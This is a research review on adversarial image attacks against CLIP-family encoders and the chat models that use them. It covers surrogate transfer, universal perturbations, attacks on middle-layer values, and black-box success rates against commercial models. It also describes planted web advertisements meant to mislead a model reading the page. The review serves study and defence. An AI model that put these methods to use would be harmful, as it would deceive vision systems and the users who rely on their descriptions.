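- AP50 measures how reliably a detector draws boxes around the right objects. A box counts if its overlap with the correct one, calculated in the same way, is at least 50%.
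- CIDEr compares a caption with captions written by people. Shared phrases raise the score, unusual ones most of all, and it can exceed 100.
- Question accuracy is the percentage of answers that agree with those people gave.

The researchers used a budget of 8/255 throughout and tried two surrogates, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-L. Unlike ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters.

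| Victim and its encoder | Measure | Original images | Altered on ViT-B/16 | Altered on ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, ViT-B | mIoU | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
| SAN, ViT-L | mIoU | 57.70 | 14.37 | 26.18 |
| ZegFormer, ViT-B | mIoU | 41.27 | 9.05 | 7.64 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | mIoU | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |
| Detic, classes seen in training | AP50 | 51.10 | 20.12 | 15.37 |
| Detic, unseen classes | AP50 | 27.81 | 5.17 | 3.87 |
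| OpenFlamingo, ViT-L/14 | CIDEr | 87.3 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| LLaVA, ViT-L/14 | CIDEr | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA, ViT-L/14 | Question accuracy | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

Different systems sometimes made the same mistake. For one altered photograph, most of them reported a person who wasn't there, perhaps partly because people are the most common object in the detectors' training images.

Hu and colleagues call a surrogate and a victim "matching" if their encoders have the same architecture, even if their weights differ. The surrogates were open copies of CLIP trained on LAION, whereas LLaVA uses a larger CLIP encoder from OpenAI, so the LLaVA results are for a different encoder trained in a similar way. FC-CLIP probably has the same weights as its surrogate. It uses a frozen ConvNeXt version of CLIP, which OpenAI never released, so both may well have come from the same public file. The altered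 images reduced FC-CLIP's score almost to zero.

### Why question answering held up better

With the stronger surrogate, the two question-answering systems kept about 67% of their normal accuracy on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models often answer from the wording of the question. A model can answer that a banana is yellow without using the picture, but the wording helps much less when it has to describe a scene. The same attack left LLaVA with 70% of its question accuracy but only 53% of its caption score, which supports this explanation.

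The 67% also depends on the choice of surrogate. Neither system shared its encoder with the attacker, and question answering did much worse in a test where attacker and victim used the same one. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered images using only the victim's image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Like PRM, it lowers the cosine similarity between original and altered patch features, but only for the encoder's final output. It was tested on LLaVA-1.5 at 4/255, half the Oxford budget.

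| Task for LLaVA-1.5 | Original images | Altered images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | 115.5 | 7.1 | 6% |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 74.5 | 38.4 | 52% |
| Questions needing outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 58.9 | 21.9 | 37% |
| Questions about text in the picture (TextVQA) | 37.1 | 10.1 | 27% |

The Oxford group also used OK-VQA, so much of the resilience they saw probably came from the difference between encoders. The order of the question sets fits the guessing explanation. VQAv2 contains many yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by luck, but a model has little chance of guessing the name on a shop sign it can't see.

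Mei and colleagues also measured attention, the weight that a language model gives to each part of its input. LLaVA gave the instructions an average weight of 0.47 when answering questions and 0.35 when writing captions, and gave the image 0.08 and 0.10. These figures are consistent with the earlier evidence, but the image's weight differs little between the two tasks, and attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer.

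### Attacking the encoder or the task

*VEAttack* supports the argument that an attacker can ignore everything after a shared encoder. Mei and colleagues used only the encoder, without the correct captions, and cut LLaVA-1.5's caption score to 7.1. At the same budget, the attack by Schlarmann and colleagues, which used all of LLaVA-1.5 and the correct captions, cut the score to 3.1. When Mei and colleagues added the language model to their own attack, the search took nearly four times as long and the score was 7.3.

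An image designed to attack one task is less effective against another. The same researchers optimised images through the whole model to spoil its answers to VQAv2 questions, and those images lowered the caption score only to 58.5. In the Oxford results, images that maximised SAN's segmentation errors lowered LLaVA's caption score only from 106.9 to 100.7, while PRM cut it to 57.0. An attack on a task's final output exploits how that particular model uses the features, and another model may use them differently.

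Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach a different conclusion in *Bridging the Task Gap*. They report that images made by attacking detection or segmentation often transfer better than images made by attacking CLIP's usual task of matching pictures with captions. One of the models they tested was DenseCLIP, a detector fine-tuned from OpenAI's CLIP. They define attack success as the percentage by which a score falls. Images made on DenseCLIP reduced CLIP's success at finding the right caption by 9.0%, and images made on CLIP reduced DenseCLIP's detection score by 15.8%. Neither kind transferred well between these two models, and the detection images transferred less well.

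The paper's own method, MT-AdvCLIP, first attacks the detector with a budget of 6/255 and then CLIP with another 2/255. It achieved 78.8% on detection and 99.5% on caption matching, although another table in the paper gives 89.8% for what appears to be the same detection test. With the order reversed and the same budgets, it achieved 98.0% on detection and 14.5% on caption matching, because the second attack largely undid the first. Since the method uses the weights of both models, the result shows that one image can deceive a fine-tuned copy and its parent, but not that an attacker who has only the parent could make such an image.

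The 15.8% figure is a reason not to assume that a flaw survives fine-tuning. However, the attack that produced it targeted the matching of whole pictures with captions, while a detector relies on features of individual regions. PRM might have transferred better, but Liu and colleagues did not try it.

The features an attack targets also affect which tasks it harms most. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) compared attacks on an encoder's final embedding with attacks on its attention, the mechanism by which image patches exchange information. Attacking the embedding did more harm to classification, while attacking attention did more harm to captioning and segmentation, which depend on where things are in the picture. The segmentation tests used DINOv2, whose score fell from 0.450 to 0.010, so an encoder trained without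 captions can be just as fragile as CLIP. Training on captions might still explain why different encoders fail on the same images.

### How much of the transfer comes from training on captions

Hu and colleagues think that using CLIP as the surrogate matters. Their main evidence comes from repeating PRM with surrogates of the same architecture that had been trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. Seven segmentation models kept an average of 36% of their normal scores when the surrogate was CLIP's ViT-B/16, and 68% when it was the classifier. The CLIP surrogate therefore did about twice as much damage, but the classifier still removed nearly a third of the score without any training on captions.

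Besides having captions, LAION is far larger and more varied than ImageNet, and its size or variety could also make an encoder trained on it a better surrogate. The researchers credit a combination of data, training objective and other settings. The ConvNeXt results probably exaggerate the CLIP surrogate's advantage, because for some victims they compare a surrogate that has the victim's own weights with one that doesn't. A third ConvNeXt surrogate, trained on LAION captions and then fine-tuned to classify ImageNet, did slightly more damage than the plain CLIP version to four victims and slightly less to three. Fine-tuning for classification evidently doesn't spoil a surrogate, so the advantage must come from the earlier training, though either the images or the captions could be responsible.

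The harm to unseen classes is a second piece of evidence. The detectors had learned to draw boxes for 48 classes, and the test added 17 others. Under the strongest attack, they kept 29% of their normal score on the familiar classes and 14% on the new ones. This could be because recognising a new class depends on what CLIP learned from captions, or because new classes are harder, so any damage affects them more. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because one detector, CORA, scored almost equally on both groups before the attack (36.81 and 35.49) but fell to 3.39 on familiar classes and 1.35 on new ones.

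But the detectors may not have inherited their weakness from CLIP's image encoder. The ConvNeXt surrogate did more damage than ViT-B/16 to all six, although the study lists five as ViT-B/16 systems. A likely reason is that many detectors of this type, including Detic, process the picture with a separate convolutional network and use CLIP only for the embeddings of class names. Their failures would then be evidence that altered images transfer between image networks generally.

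Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compare the surrogates more directly in a later paper, *Grounding-Driven Attack*. They made adversarial images on four encoders at 8/255 and gave them to LLaVA-1.5. They counted an attack as successful if another AI model judged that LLaVA's caption didn't fit the original picture. Their own attack concentrates on the parts of the picture that a caption mentions. Their table also includes Attack-Bard, an older attack that uses no text.

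| Surrogate | Attack guided by a caption | Attack without text |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% | 38.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% | 21.0% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% | 24.6% |
| DINOv2 | 19.6% | 16.4% |

As a surrogate, SigLIP did about as well as the smaller CLIP, despite its different loss. DINOv2 probably did even worse than its percentages suggest. By CLIP's similarity scores, LLaVA's captions for the images altered using DINOv2 fitted the original pictures as well as its captions for unaltered ones, so most of the "successes" may be ordinary captioning mistakes or errors by the judge. DINOv2's poor result is better evidence for the role of captions than the ImageNet comparison, since DINOv2 is also a general-purpose encoder, but it was trained on different pictures from SigLIP. Settling the question would require training two encoders of the same design on the same pictures, one with captions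 and one without, and comparing them as surrogates.

Even if captions help, they don't guarantee transfer. Mei and colleagues list Qwen-VL's encoder as a very large member of the CLIP family, but images made on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lowered Qwen-VL's caption score only from 138.5 to 131.2, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Images made on Qwen-VL's encoder did not harm LLaVA at all. The researchers suspect that extensive further training had moved Qwen-VL's features away from those of ordinary CLIP. Their attack also lacked PRM's random resizing and its attack on every layer, so a stronger attack might have done more.

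Mei and colleagues got much better transfer by using FARE as the surrogate. FARE is a version of CLIP that Schlarmann and colleagues had trained to resist adversarial images. Images made on FARE cut Qwen-VL's score to 101.4. On MiniGPT-4, another VLM with a different encoder, images made on ordinary CLIP lowered the score from 96.7 to 55.2, while those made on FARE lowered it to 8.9. Mei and colleagues explain that small changes exploiting ordinary CLIP's quirks are enough to deceive it. FARE resists such changes, so the search has to alter features that other encoders also depend on.

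## One fixed perturbation that works on many images and many encoders

PRM and VEAttack search for new pixel changes for every image, so corrupting a video means repeating the search for each frame. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first made such patterns for ordinary image classifiers, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Huang and colleagues' X-Transfer uses up to 64 public CLIP-type encoders to compute one, and the pattern also works on encoders outside that set. Some researchers, as in *VisInject* (2026), instead use "universal" to describe an image meant to produce the same phrase whatever the user asks.

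### Why one pattern can work on many photographs

In the earlier example, a stop-sign photograph had the embedding (4, 3), and a coordinated change of 4/255 lowered the second number by 2.36. Suppose another stop-sign photograph has the same embedding but responds differently to changes in some pixel values. If a 4/255 pattern moves 60% of the values in the direction that lowers the second number and 40% in the direction that raises it, the second number falls by only a fifth as much, or 0.47. The photograph still scores 0.93 for "stop sign" and 0.85 for "fire hydrant". At 12/255, the second number falls by 1.42, the scores become 0.85 and 0.93, and CLIP classifies the photograph as a fire hydrant.

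A universal pattern fits each image less well than a pattern made for that image, so it usually needs a larger budget. X-Transfer uses a budget of 12/255. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which presents another universal attack, reports that transfer is still limited in some cases at low budgets.

The search averages over many photographs to find a pattern that works on most of them. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of photographs affects success in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. They used public encoders to make patterns that would cause GPT-4o to describe an altered photograph as if it were a picture chosen by the attacker, limiting pixel changes to 16/255. An attempt succeeded if an AI judge rated GPT-4o's captions for the altered photograph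 and the chosen picture at least slightly similar (above 0.3). Patterns made from two photographs succeeded in 95.0% of attempts on those photographs but only 9.0% on new ones. With 20 photographs, the rates were 85.5% and 61.7%. FOA-Attack, an image-specific method, fell from 93.0% on its own photographs to 3.3% on new ones.

### Choosing the encoders that the pattern fools least

X-Transfer averages over encoders as well as photographs. It looks for the pattern δ that minimises

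average over images x of (1/k) Σ_i cos( f_i(x + δ), f_i(x) )

with no value in δ larger than 12/255. Here f_i is the i-th image encoder in use and k is the number in use at each step. Each cosine compares two embeddings from the same encoder, so the encoders can differ in design, training loss and embedding length. This simplicity seems to help. When Huang and colleagues used the more specialised loss of an earlier attack, ETU, going from one encoder to 16 brought no improvement.

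Using every encoder at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer gives each one a score and uses the k encoders with the highest scores:

score_i = R_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

R_i is a running average of encoder i's cosine similarities. A high value means the pattern has barely changed that encoder's embeddings. The second term favours encoders that X-Transfer has rarely chosen. Here n_i is the number of times it has chosen encoder i, and n is the total number of choices.

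Suppose X-Transfer has made 100 choices among three encoders. Encoder A has an average similarity of 0.5 after 50 choices, B has 0.2 after 40, and C has 0.2 after ten. Their scores are 0.93, 0.68 and 1.16. X-Transfer picks C next because ten choices give little evidence about it, so its bonus is large. Once that bonus has shrunk, A will have the highest score because the pattern fools it least.

With 16 encoders available, using one per step took 0.3 GPU-days, or about seven hours on one GPU, while using all 16 took 8.0 GPU-days and gave similar results. The selection rule contributed little. On the measure explained below, a pattern made on one encoder scored 48.4%, one made on 16 encoders chosen at random scored 66.9%, and one made with the rule scored 69.2%. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from having more encoders.

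### Results on nine unseen encoders

Huang and colleagues define the success of an untargeted attack as the relative loss of performance:

(s_clean − s_adv) / s_clean

The success rate is the drop in an encoder's accuracy between original and altered images, divided by its accuracy on the originals. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the success rate is (80 − 20)/80, or 75%. A fall from 40% to 10% also gives 75%, so the rate is not the share of images that the encoder misreads.

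They tested the patterns on nine encoders whose weights they had not used. Five were OpenAI's own CLIP encoders. The others were a SigLIP, an EVA-CLIP, a CLIPA and a MetaCLIP, which differ from OpenAI's in their training data, method or size. The task was zero-shot classification on eight datasets. The last column below leaves out three of the datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs).

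| Pattern | Average loss, eight datasets | Average loss, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method (C-PGC) | 51.6% | 39.2% |
| X-Transfer objective, 1 surrogate | 48.4% | 30.8% |
| X-Transfer, 16 surrogates | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| X-Transfer, 32 surrogates | 73.6% | 63.2% |
| X-Transfer, 64 surrogates | 75.6% | 66.0% |

The gains shrink quickly. Doubling the set from 16 to 32 encoders added 4.4 points, and doubling it again added 2.0. One reason is that the attack was already close to its maximum effect on three datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing still gets 10% right. If an encoder's normal accuracy is 90%, falling to 10% is a relative drop of 89%, and the pattern made on 16 encoders already caused a drop of 86.6%. The gains on the other five datasets were larger but also shrank, from 7.1 points to 2.8.

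Another likely reason is that many of the added encoders resemble ones already in the set. The 64 include pairs saved one epoch apart in the same training run, and three versions of one very large ConvNeXt. The larger sets also contain bigger encoders, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of using more encoders from the effect of using better ones.

The pattern can influence the label more than the original image does. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 99.2% of altered CIFAR-100 images "ray", the fish. These images are only 32 pixels wide before enlargement, so they contain little detail to offset the pattern. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the most common label was "jay", given to 18.0% of altered images.

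The same method can also make an encoder match images to a text the attacker chooses. Huang and colleagues added the attacker's text to each dataset's list of labels and counted a success when the encoder picked it. Across ten texts and the nine encoders, patterns made on 64 surrogates succeeded 80.4% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 75.6%, which measures lost performance.

For adversarial patches, average relative loss rose from 55.9% with 32 surrogates to 96.0% with 64. The search penalised large patches less when it used more surrogates, so the patches may have been bigger, which could explain this apparent exception to the shrinking gains.

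### Whether a different CLIP-type encoder protects the victim

The results suggest that choosing SigLIP or MetaCLIP instead of OpenAI's CLIP gives developers limited protection against attacks on CLIP. The pattern made on 16 surrogates is the fairest test, because that set contained no SigLIP or MetaCLIP encoder. With this pattern, the nine victims lost an average of 97.5% of their performance on CIFAR-100. No victim can lose more than 100%, so even the most resistant one lost at least 77.5%.

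CIFAR-100 was the easiest dataset to attack, and results for individual victims may differ widely from the averages for full-size photographs. When Huang and colleagues broke the results down by encoder, X-Transfer beat the earlier methods on every victim and dataset. When they used all 64 surrogates, however, some of the "unseen" victims were related to models in that set. It included a larger SigLIP trained on the same data as the SigLIP victim, a close relative of the EVA-CLIP victim and several smaller MetaCLIPs. An attacker can download such relatives too, so the test is realistic, but it is weaker evidence about encoders with no public relatives.

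Diversity among encoders hinders an attacker with a single surrogate. C-PGC patterns made on OpenAI's ResNet-101, a convolutional network, caused an average loss of about 24%, less than half the loss caused by C-PGC's best pattern from a ViT-B/16. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) made universal patches for infrared images on one encoder at a time and tested them on encoders from OpenAI, OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and EVA-CLIP. Patches made on OpenAI's encoder changed 94% to 100% of that encoder's predictions but averaged only 31% to 51% across the victim encoders. Those made on MetaCLIP averaged 13% to 28%.

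A company that runs two CLIP-type encoders as a check on each other therefore gets some protection against a hurried attacker, but much less against one who takes a few hours to combine public encoders, because one pattern may mislead both of the company's encoders. Adversarially fine-tuned encoders resisted this kind of pattern far better than ordinary ones, but that advantage did not extend to the patches.

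The nine victims did not include SigLIP 2 or the encoders that developers have since derived from it. These newer encoders are still recognisably CLIP-type. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Qwen's new encoder reaches 84.6% in zero-shot classification on ImageNet after a stage of CLIP pretraining, against 84.2% for SigLIP 2. X-Transfer's objective would allow an attacker to add such encoders to the surrogate set, but the results on the nine victims don't show how well patterns from the older set work on them.

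### Why some chat models suffered much more than others

Huang and colleagues also tested the patterns on four VLMs by adding them to the input images. The table shows the relative drop in caption score (CIDEr) or question accuracy for the pattern made using 64 encoders. VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

| Victim | Encoder | COCO captions | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
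|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |

The attack is much weaker here than an image-specific attack on the victim's own encoder, such as VEAttack, which removed 94% of LLaVA-1.5's caption score at a third of the budget. Using more surrogate encoders did not always strengthen the attack. On VizWiz, all four models lost slightly less with the 64-encoder pattern than with the 32-encoder one.

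BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 share an encoder, yet the same pattern hurt one far more than the other. This is consistent with the shared-encoder argument. An untargeted pattern isn't designed to match another picture's features, and two language models can react differently to the unusual features it produces. The researchers also stretched the 224 × 224 pixel pattern to different sizes, 364 pixels across for BLIP-2 and 448 for MiniGPT-4, because both models take larger images.

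The 4.0% probably also reflects MiniGPT-4's low accuracy before any attack. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues found that a version of it answered only 24.2% of ordinary VQAv2 questions correctly. On yes-or-no questions it scored 31.7%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that gets so little from the image will seem robust when the image is perturbed.

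The models made similar mistakes. LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 all described a book cover when shown an altered river landscape. To a person, the patterns look like buildings and scraps of nonsensical text, which may be why the models described covers and titles. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 still mentioned the river, so the pattern had added false content without erasing the real scene. That would explain why captions kept much of their score.

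Patterns aimed at a target text usually did more damage. They lowered COCO caption scores by an average of 45.9% for LLaVA and 70.7% for OpenFlamingo, though BLIP-2's score fell less than before. When the target was "A great white shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA described a night-time city as having a shark flying over it. The models rarely repeated the target's wording, so an attacker could use such a pattern to introduce an idea into a caption but not to reliably control how it was phrased.

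### A pattern aimed at the encoder's middle layers

X-Transfer uses only each encoder's final embedding. Kim and colleagues instead looked for the part of the encoder where a change most harms the language model. In each layer, every image patch has a query, a key and a value. Comparing queries with keys determines the attention weights between patches, and the values carry the information that passes between them.

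Kim and colleagues made a separate universal pattern against each of these components in the early, middle and late layers, and compared the language model's internal state with and without the pattern. For LLaVA-1.5, attacking the middle-layer values reduced the cosine similarity between the two states to 0.41, while attacking the values in all layers left it at 0.98. They suggest that the encoder combines local details into larger meanings in the middle layers. A search over all layers can also lower its average loss by changing layers that matter little to the language model.

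PRM worked better when it attacked every layer, but the models it attacked used CLIP's features in many different ways. Kim and colleagues attacked only one kind of model and could test which layers mattered to it. In some models, the choice of layers matters more than the choice to attack values rather than queries or keys. In InstructBLIP, for example, attacking any one of the three in the middle layers changed between 91% and 94% of answers.

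The resulting attack, VEV-UAP, optimizes one pattern, with a budget of 16/255, to turn the middle-layer values as far as possible from their original directions, averaged over images and layers. The table gives VQAv2 scores and includes a universal attack on the same encoder's final embeddings. That attack's objective is close to X-Transfer's with one surrogate.

| Victim | Encoder | Original images | Attack on final embeddings | VEV-UAP |
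|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI CLIP | 80.0 | 72.1 | 0.3 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 75.6 | 69.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen's own | 78.8 | 45.7 | 42.8 |

Having LLaVA-1.5's exact encoder did not guarantee a strong attack. Attacking the encoder's final embeddings removed only a tenth of the score, while attacking the values removed nearly all of it. LLaVA often responded with repetitive or meaningless phrases, which a user would notice more easily than a plausible wrong answer.

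Qwen2.5-VL is the newest of these models, and its developers trained its encoder from scratch, but it still lost 46% of its score under VEV-UAP. Replacing OpenAI's encoder with another whose weights are public therefore does not remove the weakness, because the attacker can study the new weights instead.

One pattern made on EVA-CLIP worked on both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which have different language models. Kim and colleagues did not test a pattern on a VLM with a different encoder, so their results support the argument about shared weights but not X-Transfer's broader finding.

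High-quality JPEG compression weakened VEV-UAP considerably against LLaVA-1.5 but only slightly against Qwen2.5-VL. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that differed clearly in meaning from the original captions fell from 95.3% to 49.1%. When the researchers asked the model twice about the same unaltered image, the share was 9.2%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share fell from 98.7% to 94.2%, although its captions also varied more without an attack (24.8%).

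### Patterns that anyone can download

Huang and colleagues published X-TransferBench, a collection of their patterns and those from earlier methods, along with tools for testing them. Anyone can add a stored pattern to an image without needing a surrogate or a search. Developers can use the patterns in the same way to compare encoders before building on one.

Universal patterns suit attackers who control some of the images a model sees but don't know what will appear beside them. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) give the example of altered advertisements on a web page that a model reads. They use a complete VLM to train a few patterns to draw the model's attention away from unaltered images, so that one altered advertisement can make the model misread other pictures on the page.

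A defender who has a copy of a fixed pattern can search incoming images for it. This should work against patterns taken unchanged from a public collection. It would not work for long against an attacker willing to spend another seven hours making a new pattern.

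## Commercial models with undisclosed encoders, and where transfer fails

An attacker cannot download the encoder inside GPT-6 or Gemini, but may still be able to attack these models with images made using public CLIP encoders. Researchers have tested this since 2023, and the results depend heavily on the attacker's goal. Such images now lead many commercial models to describe things that aren't in the picture, but images made to extract forbidden answers have mostly failed on models other than those used to make them.

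### From Bard to GPT-4o

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, altered 100 photographs within a budget of 16/255 and asked the chatbot to describe them. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard misidentified the main object, though their definition does not specify who judged this. One attack pushed each image's embedding away from the original's in three public encoders, including CLIP, and succeeded on 22% of the images. The other searched for images that would make three complete open VLMs produce a false sentence, and succeeded on 10%. The researchers suggest that commercial and open models have similar image encoders but very different language models.

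Using several surrogates helped here too. In a smaller test on 20 photographs, no single encoder produced more than one success, but all three together produced four. The 100 images from the first attack also deceived GPT-4V (45%), Bing Chat (26%) and ERNIE Bot (86%). Bing Chat rejected another 30% because it detected noise in them.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, set the harder goal of making the victim model describe a second picture, chosen by the attacker. Their method, M-Attack, uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates. At each step it adjusts the altered image so that the embedding of a random crop moves towards that of the target picture. Matching the whole image instead brought the surrogates' embeddings closest to the target but transferred worst, probably because the changes relied on quirks of the surrogates. With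 cropping, the changes have to work in many partial views, and they start to contain recognisable details of the target.

As in the GPT-4o tests of universal patterns, an attack counted as a success if a GPT-based judge rated the similarity of the victim model's captions for the two pictures above 0.3. For a stricter measure, people wrote keywords for each target, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checked which keywords the model's description matched. The researchers reviewed a fifth of GPT-4o's decisions by hand.

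| Victim | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 | Every keyword matched at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% | 3% |

GPT-4o's descriptions therefore usually resembled the target but rarely covered all of it. The 0.3 threshold is lenient, but unrelated pictures seldom pass it. An older attack with a single CLIP surrogate scored 2% or less on the same test.

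The 95% is not directly comparable with the 22% for Bard, because the Bard attack did not have to produce a particular description. But Li and colleagues also ran the Bard study's search method on GPT-4o in their own test, at the same budget, and it scored 9%, so the rise to 95% came from a better attack.

### Tests on models of 2026

The same laboratory later found that M-Attack's search was unstable. A vision transformer's patches lie on a fixed grid, so moving a crop by a few pixels changes what every patch contains. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, report that two crops sharing most of their pixels can have nearly perpendicular gradients. Their new version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of several crops at each step. If one crop's gradient has variance σ², and the deviations of different crops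 have an average correlation of ρ, the average over K crops has a variance of at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ²

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls to 19% of its original value. The changes that remain after averaging help in most crops, so they are more likely to affect an encoder that divides the image differently.

The table gives success rates for six commercial models at 16/255, using 100 image pairs and the same 0.3 threshold. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models attacked, scored both measures.

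| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, every keyword matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% |

OpenAI's models have become harder to deceive, while Anthropic's have become easier. M-Attack's success rate was 95% on GPT-4o and 98% on GPT-5, but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge changed between the two studies, but a stricter or more lenient one should have moved both companies' figures in the same direction.

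Small differences between victim models mean little, because what appears to be the same test on GPT-6 Luna gives 76%, 72% and 58% in different tables of the paper. A larger run with 1,000 pairs gave 52% to 61% for the three GPT-6 models, while no earlier attack exceeded 36%.

The perturbation budget matters more. At 4/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 13% to 20% of images against the GPT-6 models and 20% against Gemini, but 57% against Grok. People told to look for alterations identified 42% of the images altered at 16/255 and 27% of those altered at 8/255.

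Longer reasoning gave almost no protection. The attack succeeded on 100% of images with GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and 99% at high effort. It succeeded on 98% with OpenAI's o3, which sometimes zoomed in on a suspicious area but still gave an answer close to the target picture. This fits the shared-encoder argument, since reasoning starts from features the encoder has already produced.

Cleaning the image first can help, but JPEG compression still left the success rate on GPT-4o at 97%. Regenerating much of the picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, cut it to 7%, but a model given the regenerated picture may miss details of the real one.

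### What a successful attack reveals about a hidden encoder

M-Attack's success on GPT-4o doesn't establish that GPT-4o contains CLIP, even though the attack uses CLIP surrogates. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with different pairs of surrogates, and the results show why. These tests were on older models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
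| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |

DINOv2 learned without captions, yet it was nearly as good a surrogate as CLIP with the same patch size. If successful transfer from CLIP showed that GPT-4o contains CLIP, the first row would also show that it contains DINOv2. A simpler explanation is that all these encoders learned to distinguish objects by training on large, varied image collections, and came to depend on some of the same features, which the attack alters. A company that trains its own encoder on similar data, with a similar objective, could therefore have much the same weakness without using any public weights.

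The result also qualifies earlier evidence about captions. In the *Grounding-Driven Attack* experiments, DINOv2 was the weakest of four surrogates against LLaVA-1.5, but those tests used one surrogate at a time and half the budget. Training on captions may make an encoder a better surrogate, but a strong attack may not require it. Adding DINOv2 and a small open VLM to M-Attack-V2's CLIP surrogates raised its success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points, so an attacker who doesn't know a model's encoder has good reason to try surrogates other than CLIP.

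A failed attack is just as weak as evidence about a model's encoder. Claude 3.7 looked almost immune to three of the pairs, but the fourth succeeded on 70% of images. The other three may have failed because its encoder uses large patches, or because Anthropic resizes images in a way that removes fine changes. Either could be true whether or not the encoder is related to CLIP.

### False matches in shared embedding spaces

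Some systems have no language model and use embeddings directly, for instance to search a collection of pictures and sounds. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked two public encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which extend versions of CLIP to sound. They paired each image with a random false label and counted a success when the encoder chose that label, so they needed no judge. With the weights available, a perturbation budget of 1/255 was enough for 93% success on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. On ImageBind, altered images matched their false labels much more closely than unaltered images matched their true ones, with average similarities of 0.57 and 0.29.

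The false matches also misled models that used the embeddings for other purposes. At 16/255, an image generator working from the altered embeddings produced pictures that a classifier gave the attacker's label 64% of the time. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025), a later study of defences, reported a similar rate of 62%. Zhang and colleagues also altered thermal images of streets and pedestrians to match the text "A criminal with a gun". GPT-4o rated about two-thirds of the resulting descriptions unsafe, but none of the descriptions of the original images. The attack worked without using the image generator or the language model, as expected when the encoder weights are identical.

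Transfer was much less reliable. Images made on an open CLIP vision transformer fooled ImageBind every time but fooled AudioCLIP, which is based on a convolutional network called ResNet-50, only 1% of the time. Images made on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP fooled AudioCLIP 88% of the time and never fooled ImageBind. Images made using both CLIP models together fooled ImageBind every time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time.

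However, that AudioCLIP was a partly trained version, kept for compatibility with CLIP. None of the images transferred to the fully fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning can therefore remove the advantage of knowing which model the victim was fine-tuned from, at least for this attack.

Amazon's Titan, a commercial embedding service, was even harder to fool. Only 3% of the images made on open CLIP encoders deceived it without further changes. The researchers then used those images as starting points for a search that sent altered versions to Titan and measured the returned embeddings. This raised the success rate to 42%, with each image taking about 18,000 queries and costing about $1.08. The same search without CLIP reached 30%, so most of the success came from the queries.

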